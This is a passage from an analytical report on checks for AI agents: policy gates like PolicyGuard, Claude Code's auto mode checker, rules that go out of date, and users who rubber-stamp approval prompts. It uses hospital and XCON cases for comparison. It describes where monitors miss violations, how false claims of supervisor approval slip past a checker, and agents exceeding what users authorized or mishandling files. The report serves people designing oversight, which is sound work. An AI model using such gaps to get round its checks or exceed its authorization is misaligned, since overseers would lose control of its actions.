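Tether can overestimate what an agent has learned. A search through every file on a computer opens secret files too, and Tether counts them as read by the agent, even if the search found nothing there. This caused 17 of its 74 false blocks. Another 50 involved changes to protected files that the task hadn't called for, and asking the user about these might be better than refusing them.

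Like *Sapien*'s rules, Tether's can't distinguish harmful from harmless content in a file the agent is allowed to change. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other need a model to inspect the content, because no formal rule could classify them.

### A model that judges each action in context

A second AI model can read a conversation and recognize that "sure, go ahead" means yes. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) argue mathematically for giving a checker the conversation. Suppose an agent makes 100 identical calls to refund $80, and the customer has confirmed in 80 of the cases. A gate that checks only the call has to treat all 100 alike, however good its code, because the call doesn't show whether the customer confirmed. Allowing them all produces 20 mistakes, and refusing them all produces 80. Kang and colleagues found that 29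 of 43 requirements in τ²-bench's airline policy depend on the conversation or on earlier tool results.

Before each call that changes data, PolicyGuard's model reads the conversation, the policy and a checklist for that tool. It marks each item as met or not, then allows the call or tells the agent what is missing. The researchers compared it with ToolGuard, which uses code to check the values in a call but doesn't have access to the conversation. The table shows how many of 50 airline tasks each agent completed in all four attempts, and how many of the agent's data-changing calls each checker blocked.

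| Agent | Completed, no checker | Completed, ToolGuard | Completed, PolicyGuard | Blocked, ToolGuard | Blocked, PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% | 73.9% | 44.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% | 78.5% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% | 71.1% | 57.8% |

With PolicyGuard, all three agents refused forbidden requests in every attempt at the 24 tasks that called for refusal. When the researchers hid the conversation from a simpler version of the checker, which had no checklist, the agent completed none of 104 runs that required a change to the data. Outside the airline setting, completion rose by only about one percentage point in both retail and telecom.

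PolicyGuard added an average of 1.7 to 3.8 messages to runs in which the agent had to change something, fewer than ToolGuard did. False claims could also get past PolicyGuard. When simulated customers lied that a supervisor had approved their request, the number of tasks the agent refused correctly in all four attempts fell from 24 to 21.

Yu and colleagues built their own version of this checker and found no significant difference in completed tasks between it and the coded gate. But runs with the checker took 74% longer, and each attempt to change data required another model call. With a smaller model as the checker, the agent succeeded in all five attempts on only 16% of tasks, compared with 32% for the coded gate.

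Two other systems combine models with more formal checks. In GuardAgent, a model writes and runs code to check each request. ShieldAgent has a model extract rules from policy documents and combines them with probabilities to judge an agent's actions. Kang and colleagues point out that even if the reasoning is exact once the rules exist, the rules may not match the policy.

Models also get plain facts wrong. To test the rules they used to measure violations, Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge a sample of about 160 calls. Its judgments differed from the rules' results on 77. According to the records, the model was wrong in 30 of these cases and the rules were wrong in three. For example, the model treated bookings made 23 hours earlier as having missed a 24-hour deadline. Another 43 disagreements depended on how to interpret the policy, mostly on what counts as confirmation. The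 shop would do best to use code for sums and deadlines, and a model to read what the customer wrote.

Claude Code's auto mode is a model-based checker in everyday use. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it allows low-risk actions, such as reading files, without a check. For other actions, a model sees the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow a bad action. The model first makes a quick judgment that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about only the calls it flagged. On 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's employees, this second step cut false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it also raised missed violations from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. With so few actions, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Later testing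 with the safety firm Apollo Research lowered the miss rate on a separate set of artificial attacks from 12% to 7%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but interpreted the user's words as permitting more than they did. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The gate that searched for "yes" made the same kind of mistake much more crudely.

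The 0.4% false-block rate applies to single calls. If mistakes were independent, a task with 25 checked calls would have about a 10% chance of at least one false block. Auto mode therefore tells the agent why it blocked a call and lets it try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, it stops and asks a person. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on most of its plans. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure tested. The manual reviewers were users who approve 97% of the requests they see, so a careful reviewer might still do better.

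## Rules that go out of date

A correct rule can become wrong even though nobody edits it. Suppose the shop's gate refuses any refund on an order with the status `fraud_check`. A year later the shop switches to a new payment system, which writes `under_review` instead. The gate still checks for `fraud_check`, but no new order has that status, so it lets suspicious refunds through.

New cases can make a rule wrong even if every name stays the same. "Refund the original payment method" works until the shop starts accepting gift cards, which customers often throw away once they have spent them. Exceptions make rules worse more gradually. The owner might exempt a batch of recalled heaters from Rule 2, then a hotel that buys in bulk, then everything sold in December. After a few years, hardly anyone can work out which refunds need a manager. If the employee who added the hotel's exemption has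 left, the others may not dare to remove it, because the rule doesn't record why it was added.

Suppose each rule has the same chance *c* of going out of date in a year. Without upkeep, the share of rules that are still right after *t* years is about

(1 − *c*)ᵗ.

If *c* is 5%, 86% of the rules are still right after three years. But a gate with 40 such rules has only a 13% chance (0.95⁴⁰) of having no outdated rules after one year.

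### XCON's 6,200 rules

Digital Equipment spent years keeping XCON, its order-checking system, up to date. Customers could choose from many computer parts, and some orders combined incompatible parts or left out an essential one. Before XCON, technical editors checked the orders by hand, which caused a bottleneck, according to Polit's *R1 And Beyond*.

John McDermott and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built the first version, called R1. McDermott explained in *The Formative Years* that the program worked out which parts to add or replace to make an order complete and consistent. It then drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components of a typical computer fitted together. Digital's factories used it regularly from January 1980, and it handled almost all orders for one family of computers. According to course notes from the University of Auckland, the system cost many millions to build,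 and Digital estimated that it saved about $40 million a year by avoiding mistakes.

The version of XCON that Digital received in 1980 had about 750 rules. It had about 1,000 when Digital's staff took over maintaining it roughly a year later, and 2,500 by the time of Polit's article in 1984. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that XCON had 6,200 rules by 1987 and that about half of them changed every year. That is about 3,100 rules a year, or a dozen every working day. Some of these changes extended XCON to more of Digital's computers rather than repairing outdated rules.

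AT&T built a similar system for telephone equipment, and some of its products changed almost as fast. In *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) thought the main problem was timing, because the people who maintained the product knowledge didn't control when the products changed. The shop's gate has the same weakness if one team maintains it and another maintains the refund tool.

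XCON still performed well in 1987, but it was becoming harder to change, partly because there weren't enough suitable people to maintain it. Most of Digital's first maintainers were engineers with no expertise in AI, and none knew the language the rules were written in. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over. Digital later set up a training program with a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

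The rules were also hard to understand. *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor, 1991) attributes this to large rule sets rarely making clear what each rule is for. For example, a programmer working on the shop's rule engine might add conditions to the Approve rule, such as "the customer has an account", so that it fires before Postage. Two years later, a colleague would probably mistake that condition for shop policy, with no way to tell that it only sets the firing order.

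Digital responded by developing a new rule language, RIME, and writing a successor to XCON in it. It also divided the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialize in part of the product range, because the full range had become too complex for one person. Soloway and colleagues assessed the new version while Digital was still writing it, so they could judge how much easier it should be to change, but not how much work it later saved.

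Yen and colleagues built a system, CLASP, in which a rule only names the operation to perform, and separate pieces of code carry it out. In the shop, a rule would contain the operation "refer to a manager", and one piece of code would contact the manager. If the shop replaced its messaging software, a programmer would have to change that code but none of the rules. Each operation also includes a way to choose between competing pieces of code, so nobody has to add false conditions to get the right one. The paper demonstrates this only on small examples, which don't show whether the design would have worked with thousands of rules.

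Fast-changing products may not explain all of XCON's upkeep. In *Knowledge maintenance*, Menzies (1999) reviewed research on keeping such systems current and concluded that written-down knowledge may never stop needing changes, even in a stable field. One expert system in the review always needed one more important addition. A shop whose products and tools never changed might still need to revise its refund rules every year.

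### Four hospital alerts

In February 2013, a researcher was demonstrating the patient record system of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The system was supposed to suggest a thyroid test for anyone who had taken the heart drug amiodarone for at least a year and hadn't had the test in the past year, but no alert appeared for several test patients. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) traced this to November 2009, when someone had changed the drug's internal code from 40 to 7099 in another system. Nobody had updated the alert, which still looked for code 40.

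The alert had failed so gradually that nobody noticed. Patients who already took the drug kept the old code, so the alert still worked for them. New patients had the new code, but they weren't due for a reminder in their first year. After that, the number of alerts fell as earlier patients stopped taking the drug and new patients replaced them.

The researchers then graphed how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had fired and looked for odd patterns. They described four failures in all.

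| Alert | What went wrong | Duration | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's code changed | Over three years | 9,774 alerts missing |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added two empty conditions to the rule | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing |
| Many alerts at once | A software upgrade changed how the system processed rules | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts |
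| Blood-clot prevention for heart patients | A drug classification service failed after a restart | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts |

Wright and colleagues made these estimates by fitting a model to the normal periods, allowing for weekends and gradual growth, and comparing its predictions with the actual number of alerts. They counted alerts, not patients, and the system could show the same alert several times in one visit.

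The amiodarone alert is a clear case of rule drift, because the rule had worked until a known change elsewhere made it wrong. The lead alert failed because someone had edited the rule itself, so it isn't a case of drift. The edit added conditions that checked the child's gender and smoking status but didn't specify any value to look for, so they were always false and the alert never fired. The researchers suspect that an employee had meant to edit a different rule. Staff were supposed to record every change in a database, but it contained no entry for the rule since 2006. The automatic log was also faulty, so the researchers had to restore backup tapes to see what the rule had looked like.

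They also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospitals' clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one such failure, and 19 had them at least once a year. Changes to codes or data fields had contributed at 18 sites, as had upgrades of the record software. The survey shows that these failures also happened outside Brigham and Women's. It can't show how common they are, because the researchers recruited through a professional mailing list and people who had experienced a failure may have been more likely to answer.

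Two years later, Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, classified 68 failures from 14 sites. The most frequent causes were mistakes in building a rule, mistakes in its underlying idea, and the introduction of new concepts or terms. Rules with either kind of mistake were wrong from the start, so only some of the 68 failures count as rule drift. In 2025, *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* listed changes in medical advice, working practice, software and hospital policy among the causes of faulty alerts.

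### Why nobody misses a silent alert

The two silent failures at Brigham and Women's lasted for years, and the two noisy ones for days or weeks. After the software upgrade, the system suggested a mammogram for a healthy two-month-old boy, and many doctors reported such alerts immediately. But a doctor who sees no reminder about a thyroid test has nothing to report and may reasonably assume the patient doesn't need the test. Of the 29 officers surveyed, 24 had learned of failures from users, and only six from reviewing reports on how the alerts performed. Collections of known failures therefore probably contain too few silent ones.

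*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent failure that was discovered by luck. An alert suggested treatment for smokers who weren't taking any medicine to help them quit. It identified these medicines from a list that the software built from their ingredients. The list included varenicline, which at first came only as a tablet. In 2021, US regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. The software automatically added the spray to the list, so the alert stopped appearing for smokers who used it for their eyes. One of the researchers thought to check after seeing an advertisement for the spray on Facebook. By contrast, when a different alert wrongly called for blood tests for patients on eye drops, doctors left comments such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!"

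A hospital can also look for silent rules by recording how often each one fires. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues did this for 226 alerts at Oregon Health and Science University over five years (*Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, 2017). An expert picked out 21 alerts whose firing graphs looked unusual. Four had faults, eight had innocent explanations, and nine remained unexplained. Neither the hospital's analysts nor its doctors had noticed any of the four faults. At this rate, a hospital with 200 alerts would get about one new fault a year, or nearly four if all the unexplained cases were faults too.

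One of the four cases concerned enoxaparin, which prevents blood clots. The hospital wanted doctors to order it through a special form, so it had put a dummy entry for the drug in the search list. Choosing the dummy set off an alert that led to the form. In 2015, during routine maintenance, a new list replaced the dummy with the real drug, which the alert didn't cover. The alert had fired 60 to 100 times a month, and afterward it fired fewer than ten times, for doctors who had saved the dummy entry among their favorites. In another case, staff switched off a flu vaccine alert after each season and twice forgot to switch it on again. A third alert applied only to a department that no longer existed in the software.

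Looking at hundreds of graphs takes time, so Kassakian and colleagues also tried a statistical test. If a rule fires *m* times in an average month, the standard version of the test treats a month as unusual when the count falls outside

*m* ± 3√*m*.

Further tests look for slower changes, such as eight counts in a row on the same side of the average. Together, the tests found 18 of the 19 unusual alerts they could be applied to. They also flagged 44 alerts that had looked normal to the expert. Because the results were compared with the expert's choices rather than with confirmed faults, they don't show what share of real failures the tests catch.

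Suppose the shop's gate refers an average of 36 refunds a month to a manager. The normal range is then 18 to 54, so a month with none would stand out at once. But the lower limit is above zero only if the monthly average, *m*, is greater than 9. If a rule that usually fires four times a month stopped working, a month with no firings would still fall within the normal range. The test for eight counts in a row would take eight months to detect the failure. Monthly counts are nearly useless for a rule that might fire once a year, such as one against refunding orders under investigation for fraud.

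Agents make this kind of monitoring even harder. If the shop switches to a better model, the model may request fewer forbidden refunds, and refusals will drop even though the gate still works. For important rules that are rarely triggered, the owner therefore needs to send a forbidden request in a test version of the shop and check that the gate refuses it. Wright and colleagues similarly recommended in 2016 that new and existing alerts be tested in the live system after every change to the rules and every major upgrade.

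### When a tool gets a new name

The enoxaparin alert failed in much the same way that a gate fails when a developer renames a tool. Suppose the gate has a Cedar rule that forbids `issue_refund` above $500 unless a manager has approved the refund. If a developer renames the tool `send_refund`, the rule never matches again. What happens next depends on the gate's default. A deny list allows a call unless some rule forbids it, while an allow list refuses a call unless some rule permits it:

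- Deny list: *x* goes ahead if no deny rule matches *x*.
- Allow list: *x* goes ahead if some allow rule matches *x*.

When a change stops every rule from matching, an allow list blocks everything, and customers would start complaining the same day. A deny list lets everything through, so the agent would get its work done faster than before, and the owner might not find out until someone audited the refunds.

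| Change | Deny list forbids `issue_refund` above $500 without approval | Allow list permits `issue_refund` up to $500 |
|---|---|---|
| The tool becomes `send_refund` | Allows refunds of any size | Refuses every refund |
| A second tool, `refund_batch`, appears | Allows batches of any size | Refuses every batch |
| The tool gains an optional `goodwill` payment on top of the refund | Allows $400 plus $600 goodwill | Allows $400 plus $600 goodwill |
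| The tool now pays at once instead of at the end of the day | Allows the same calls as before | Allows the same calls as before |

An allow list is clearly better in the first two rows but no better in the last two. The third row has a simple fix: list every value a call may contain and have the gate refuse calls with any others. The last row is harder to fix because the call looks exactly the same as before. If a manager used to review the day's refunds each afternoon and cancel mistakes, the faster tool has removed that safeguard without changing anything the gate can read.

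Cedar refuses any call that no rule permits, but a developer can easily override this default. The rules that Mondl and colleagues generated for medical records began by permitting everything, so any prohibition that named a tool would stop applying if the tool were renamed. Yu and colleagues' Slack rule about a missing "recipient" value was wrong from the start, but a rule that worked until someone removed the value would fail in the same way.

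Software can catch many such mistakes before they matter. If the shop generates Cedar's list of valid actions (the schema) from the live tools, the validator will report that `issue_refund` no longer exists. If an employee maintains the schema by hand and forgets to update it, the validator will find no error, because the outdated rule still matches the outdated schema. The check should also run whenever a tool changes, not only when somebody edits a rule. In 2022, Wright and colleagues similarly suggested automatically notifying the people in charge of alerts whenever a new drug enters the database.

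### Permission lists and instruction files

Allow lists, by contrast, probably become too permissive over time. Someone complains when a missing permission stops the agent, but nothing happens when a permission is no longer needed, so nobody has a reason to remove it. The shop might let the agent export customer addresses for one product recall and still allow it three years later. The owner could delete permissions that the agent hasn't used for 90 days, but this would also remove one that the shop needs only at Christmas.

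Rules in a prompt may survive some changes better than coded rules. A model told "never use `issue_refund` above $500 without approval" may well apply the limit to `send_refund` too, because both tools do the same thing. But an outdated instruction can cause new mistakes. If a project has moved its components to a new folder and the instruction file still names the old one, a coding agent may recreate the old folder and put its work there.

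Dos Santos and colleagues counted conflicts within instruction files, and Shanto and colleagues counted differences between them, but neither count shows whether an instruction was right when it was written. To show drift, a researcher would have to find the change in a project's version history that moved a folder or replaced a tool, then check how long the instruction file kept the old name. This should be possible because many projects store code and instructions in the same history.

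Long-run data don't yet exist on coded gates for AI agents, which are only a few years old. No company has a rule set with a history as long as XCON's. Nobody knows how quickly deny rules for agents stop matching, how much permission lists grow over a decade, or how much upkeep costs each year. The hospital figures are a poor substitute, because drug codes and agent tools may change at very different speeds.

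### Rebuilding the rules from the policy

Much of XCON's upkeep was trained people editing rules by hand. The shop could instead have an AI model read the written policy and the current tool definitions, and regenerate all the rules whenever either changes. After a renaming, the new rules would use the new name. This would probably remove a lot of routine work, but no one has measured how much it saves over several years.

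Each rebuild can also introduce new mistakes. The model in Yu and colleagues' tests proposed many defective rules and left out some requirements. A rebuild prompted by one renamed tool could break or drop a rule about something else, much as the accidental edit broke the lead alert.

The written policy may also be less up to date than the rules. If an employee added the hotel's exemption directly to the gate, the model won't find it in the document, and the rebuild will remove it. AT&T had a related problem when staff copied details from its engineering drawings, the official source of product information, into ordering guides and spreadsheets that often went out of date. The company solved this with a single store of product knowledge that everyone used. If the shop wants to rebuild its rules automatically, staff have to make changes only in the policy document.

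Rebuilding the rules requires comparing the new ones with the old. A solver can look for calls that the two sets treat differently, much as Progent's solver checks whether a policy update permits anything new. If the only difference is that the hotel now needs approval for large refunds, the owner can decide in a minute whether that is right. The comparison first has to treat `issue_refund` and `send_refund` as the same tool, or it will report every refund as a difference. Replaying old recordings, as Yu and colleagues did, also requires matching the two names, since the recordings contain only the old one. The new rules could then run for a while as alerts that block nothing, as new rules do in Kalumin and Deshpande's constraint governor.

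The shop should also keep a list of calls that the gate must always refuse or always allow. Wright and colleagues advised that someone other than a rule's author should test the rule. By the same reasoning, the model that writes the rules shouldn't be the only source of this list, because it could repeat a misreading of the policy in both the rules and the list.

Menzies pointed out that the knowledge people use to maintain a system needs maintenance too. Suppose one of the shop's tests requests a $900 refund through `issue_refund` and passes if the gate refuses. After `send_refund` replaces `issue_refund`, the old deny rule still matches the old name, so the test still passes even though the agent can refund $900 through the new tool. To catch this, the test has to take the tool's name from the live system.

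## People who work around the rules

Suppose a clerk is at the counter when the faulty $900 laptop comes back on Saturday. The clerk can see that it is broken and wants to pay now, but Rule 2 requires approval from a manager, who is away until Monday. The clerk can respond in four ways:

| Response | What the clerk does | What the shop's records show |
|---|---|---|
| Use the official override | Enters the owner's emergency code and gives a reason | An exception, with the clerk's name and reason |
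| Skip the check | Pays through the card company's website instead of the refund function | No refund |
| Satisfy the check with false data | Types the manager's name in the approver column | An ordinary approved refund |
| Get the rule loosened | Complains to the owner, who gives the clerk a manager's access rights | A refund that breaks no rule |

Only the override gives the owner a record of how often Rule 2 causes trouble. The two workarounds, skipping the check and entering false data, leave the records wrong. If the owner gives the clerk a manager's rights, the records are correct, but the clerk still has those rights next week, when a refund may be less deserved.

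Some of the best evidence on these responses comes from hospitals, where researchers have followed nurses on their rounds and recorded what they did.

### Barcode checks in four Dutch hospitals

Many hospitals put barcodes on drug packages and patients' wristbands. A nurse scans both before giving a drug, and the software compares them with the prescription and sounds an alert if they don't match.

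van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020), in *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, measured how often nurses followed this procedure. Between 2014 and 2016, three pharmacy students accompanied nurses in four Dutch hospitals. The nurses knew that someone was watching but not exactly what the students were recording. After leaving out incomplete observations, the team had 5,793 occasions on which one of 272 nurses gave a drug to one of 1,230 patients. They compared each one with the ward's written procedure and counted any departure from it as a workaround. They found at least one workaround in 3,633 cases, or 62.7%.

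In 36% of those cases the nurse departed from the basic procedure, for example by scanning nothing at all. Another 28% involved the patient's barcode, often because the patient had no wristband. In 11%, the nurse scanned the drugs improperly, such as by scanning several patients' drugs together or ignoring an alert.

Workarounds were about twice as common when each nurse had six or more patients (85% of cases) as when each had five or fewer (45%). After adjusting for the ward, the time of day and several other factors, van der Veen and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 5.61, with a plausible range of 2.90 to 10.83. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in the other, where the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*) and *p* is the share of cases with a workaround. Because it compares odds rather than shares, it doesn't mean that workarounds were 5.61 times as common.

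Heavy workload is the obvious explanation, but some of the effect could come from the hospitals or their software. Two hospitals averaged four or five patients per nurse, the other two averaged six or seven, and each used different software. The time of day also suggests that workload matters. Workarounds occurred in 94% of cases on the evening round and 54% on the early morning round, and a large difference remained after adjustment. Nurses with more than two years' experience did no better than newer ones.

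In a separate analysis of the same observations, *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018) found that the odds of an error were about three times as high when the nurse had used a workaround. Most of the errors were drugs the patient should have received but didn't. The workarounds may have caused some of these errors, but a rushed nurse is also more likely both to skip a scan and to forget a drug.

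### Fifteen workarounds and 31 causes

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied why staff at five American hospitals worked around barcode scanning. Between 2003 and 2006, they watched and interviewed nurses, sat in on staff meetings and read the scanning software's logs. They identified 15 kinds of workaround. In seven, staff left out a step, such as scanning the patient. In one, they did the steps in the wrong order, recording a drug as taken before the patient had swallowed it. In the other seven, they added or changed a step, for example by muting the alarm so that it wouldn't wake patients.

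The team also found 31 probable causes. Batteries died, wireless connections dropped, and some computer carts were too big for the doors of patients' rooms. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands. On some drug packages, a label reminding staff to scan the barcode covered the barcode.

These systems also had an official override that let a nurse record a drug without a matching scan by giving a reason. In one month at four of the hospitals, nurses used it for 10.3% of the drugs they recorded and 4.2% of patient checks. Override logs miss any workaround that produces a valid scan, so they can make a check look more reliable than it is. The Dutch students could see those workarounds too, because they stood next to the nurses.

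### False data that passes the check

Some of the workarounds Koppel and colleagues saw produced valid scans. Nurses printed extra copies of patients' wristband barcodes and stuck them to carts, doorframes and clipboards, or wore several on their sleeves, so they could scan a patient's barcode without going near the bed. When a dose consisted of several tablets, some nurses scanned one package repeatedly instead of each one, a practice that would miss a package of a different strength. For high-risk drugs, some hospitals required a second nurse to confirm the drug and dose, and that nurse sometimes confirmed without looking.

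Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes the first nurse its author observed when a hospital introduced barcodes. The label on the drug was smudged, so the nurse copied and pasted the drug's label from the ordering system, which meant the software was comparing the order with itself.

People also enter false data because the true entry takes longer. If a syringe held 10 milligrams of morphine and the patient needed only 4, recording the smaller dose took extra steps, so some nurses recorded the full 10. In the shop, suppose the refund form requires a fault code but has none for "stopped working, cause unknown". The clerk will probably pick any code the form accepts, and the owner may later return a batch of heaters to the supplier for a fault that few of them had.

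Staff can also change what counts as a reportable event. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review of earlier research, mentions a study of nurses who avoided having to report errors by redefining them.

### Are staff evading safety or repairing the system?

The staff in these studies may be putting convenience ahead of safety, in which case the hospital should train or discipline them, or they may be compensating for a system that doesn't fit their work, in which case the hospital should change the system.

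Some evidence supports the harsher reading. Koppel and colleagues traced most workarounds to attempts to save time, and some nurses didn't think the scans improved safety. In the Dutch data, the shortcuts were also associated with errors, which suggests they weren't harmless.

There is broader evidence that people use workarounds to get past obstacles in the system. Koppel and colleagues judged none of the workarounds they found to be malicious. Of the 31,772 drug overrides whose reasons they could classify, 77% were reports that a barcode wouldn't scan and another 16% involved a missing or damaged barcode. Of the 6,035 patient overrides, 60% involved a missing or unreadable wristband. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* (Kuitunen, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 11 studies from six countries, and eight of the studies described workarounds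 as responses to such obstacles.

One weakness of this evidence is that much of it comes from the staff's own explanations. A nurse can easily give "won't scan" as a reason without having tried. The studies in the 2025 review also set out to look for obstacles. A stronger test is to remove an obstacle and see whether the workaround stops. Koppel and colleagues report that changes to equipment and hospital policies reduced several workarounds, but they don't say by how much.

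A workaround can solve a real problem while defeating a safeguard. When a cart won't fit through the door, a nurse can scan a spare patient barcode kept on the cart, but the scan then no longer checks that the nurse has reached the right patient. Telling the nurse to stop doesn't solve the problem with the cart. Koppel and colleagues recommend that, with rare exceptions, "it should be easier to follow policy than work around it". For the Saturday laptop, the owner could name a second person who can approve refunds by phone, and then treat a forged approval as misconduct.

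The checks were still worth having. Over one year, about 24,000 alerts at the four hospitals apparently led staff to change the drug or the patient instead of overriding the alert.

### What an override rate can and can't show

Doctors override warnings even more often than nurses override scans. In 2006, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of hospital ordering software and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety warnings.

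Better warnings may not solve this. Strom's group, which tested the near-absolute block on two drugs, also ran a trial with 1,963 clinicians on orders that combined warfarin with certain anti-inflammatory painkillers. Half saw the software's standard warning, and the others saw a customized one they had to answer. Clinicians dropped the order after 28% of the standard warnings and 25% of the customized ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

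But a high override rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless, because many of the warnings may be wrong. The same problem affects anyone who approves requests. Let *w* be the share of requests that a reviewer should refuse, *h* the share of those that the reviewer does refuse, and *g* the share of acceptable requests that the reviewer refuses by mistake. The share approved is

1 − [*wh* + (1 − *w*)*g*].

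If 3% of requests are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of all requests, and so does a reviewer who refuses 3% at random without reading any. To tell them apart, someone has to plant bad requests and count how many each reviewer catches.

### Approving an agent's actions

Approval prompts for AI agents are warnings of this kind. A coding agent stops before running a command or changing a file, and the user has to allow or refuse the action. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of these prompts, and its August 2026 figure was 97%. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before it started work. Those rejections suggest that people do read some of what an agent shows them, although a user may reject a plan as a matter of taste and not because it looks dangerous.

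Anthropic then hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Auto mode, Anthropic's AI checker, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts.

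The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic was also testing its own product before making it the default. Even so, the gap is very large. The testers caught only six commands that auto mode missed, so having them review everything as well would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

University researchers found similar habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who work in software and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Most respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges.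 Anthropic's test suggests people may overestimate how carefully they read.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was still 61%. Reviewing code can't always make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show why, but it gives little reason to expect that teaching developers about past accidents would fix the problem.

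Developers, like nurses, may also be coping with a badly designed check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports fit both descriptions). Prompts usually show only the command, so even a careful user can't tell what a routine-looking command such as `python3 setup.py` will do to their files.

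### Giving the agent too much access

Users can also stop the prompts. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Of all users, 62% have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for commands run through Bash, the program that carries out typed commands.

Others write rules that permit far more than the task requires. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created their own rule allowing Bash commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow any command that starts a general-purpose program such as Python. A user might add such a rule just to let the agent run one test script, but a Python script can do almost anything. This is the same mistake as giving the clerk all of a manager's rights so the clerk can pay for one laptop.

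When a broad rule lets actions run without further approval, the approval rate no longer reveals a problem. Auto mode ignores such rules while it is on, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode. Salerno and colleagues warn against software that treats repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since someone who has clicked "yes" 50 times may only be tired.

People who switch off approval prompts may still be supervising the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have stopped checking every action beforehand and started watching the work as a whole more closely. That works for mistakes a user can undo, but an interruption comes too late once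 the agent has sent a payment or an email.

### Which remedies have been tested

Showing fewer prompts is the simplest remedy. Anthropic's test suggests that it would help, since people caught more dangerous commands early in a session, but even then they missed about 83% of them. The test also didn't assign people to see many or few prompts, so fatigue may not be the only reason they caught fewer later.

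Approving low-risk actions automatically reduces the number of prompts while keeping the ones that matter. Claude Code's auto mode does this even for edits to files inside the user's project, because the user can review and undo them later. Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of fewer prompts from the effect of the AI checker.

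Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some relied on an AI reviewer, and some wrote rules in advance about which consequences to allow. The written rules stopped fewer of the actions in which the agent went too far. The people who wrote rules had set most of them to "ask me", so the decisions came back to them during the day, and they approved most of the bad actions.

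Changing what a prompt shows may be more promising, though the evidence is only a correlation. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected the exact lines an agent had changed were less likely to approve several kinds of dangerous action, including destructive commands and access to secrets, but these developers may simply be more careful. An experiment would have to show some users the effects of a command, such as "this deletes 340 files", show others only the command, and include dangerous requests for both groups.

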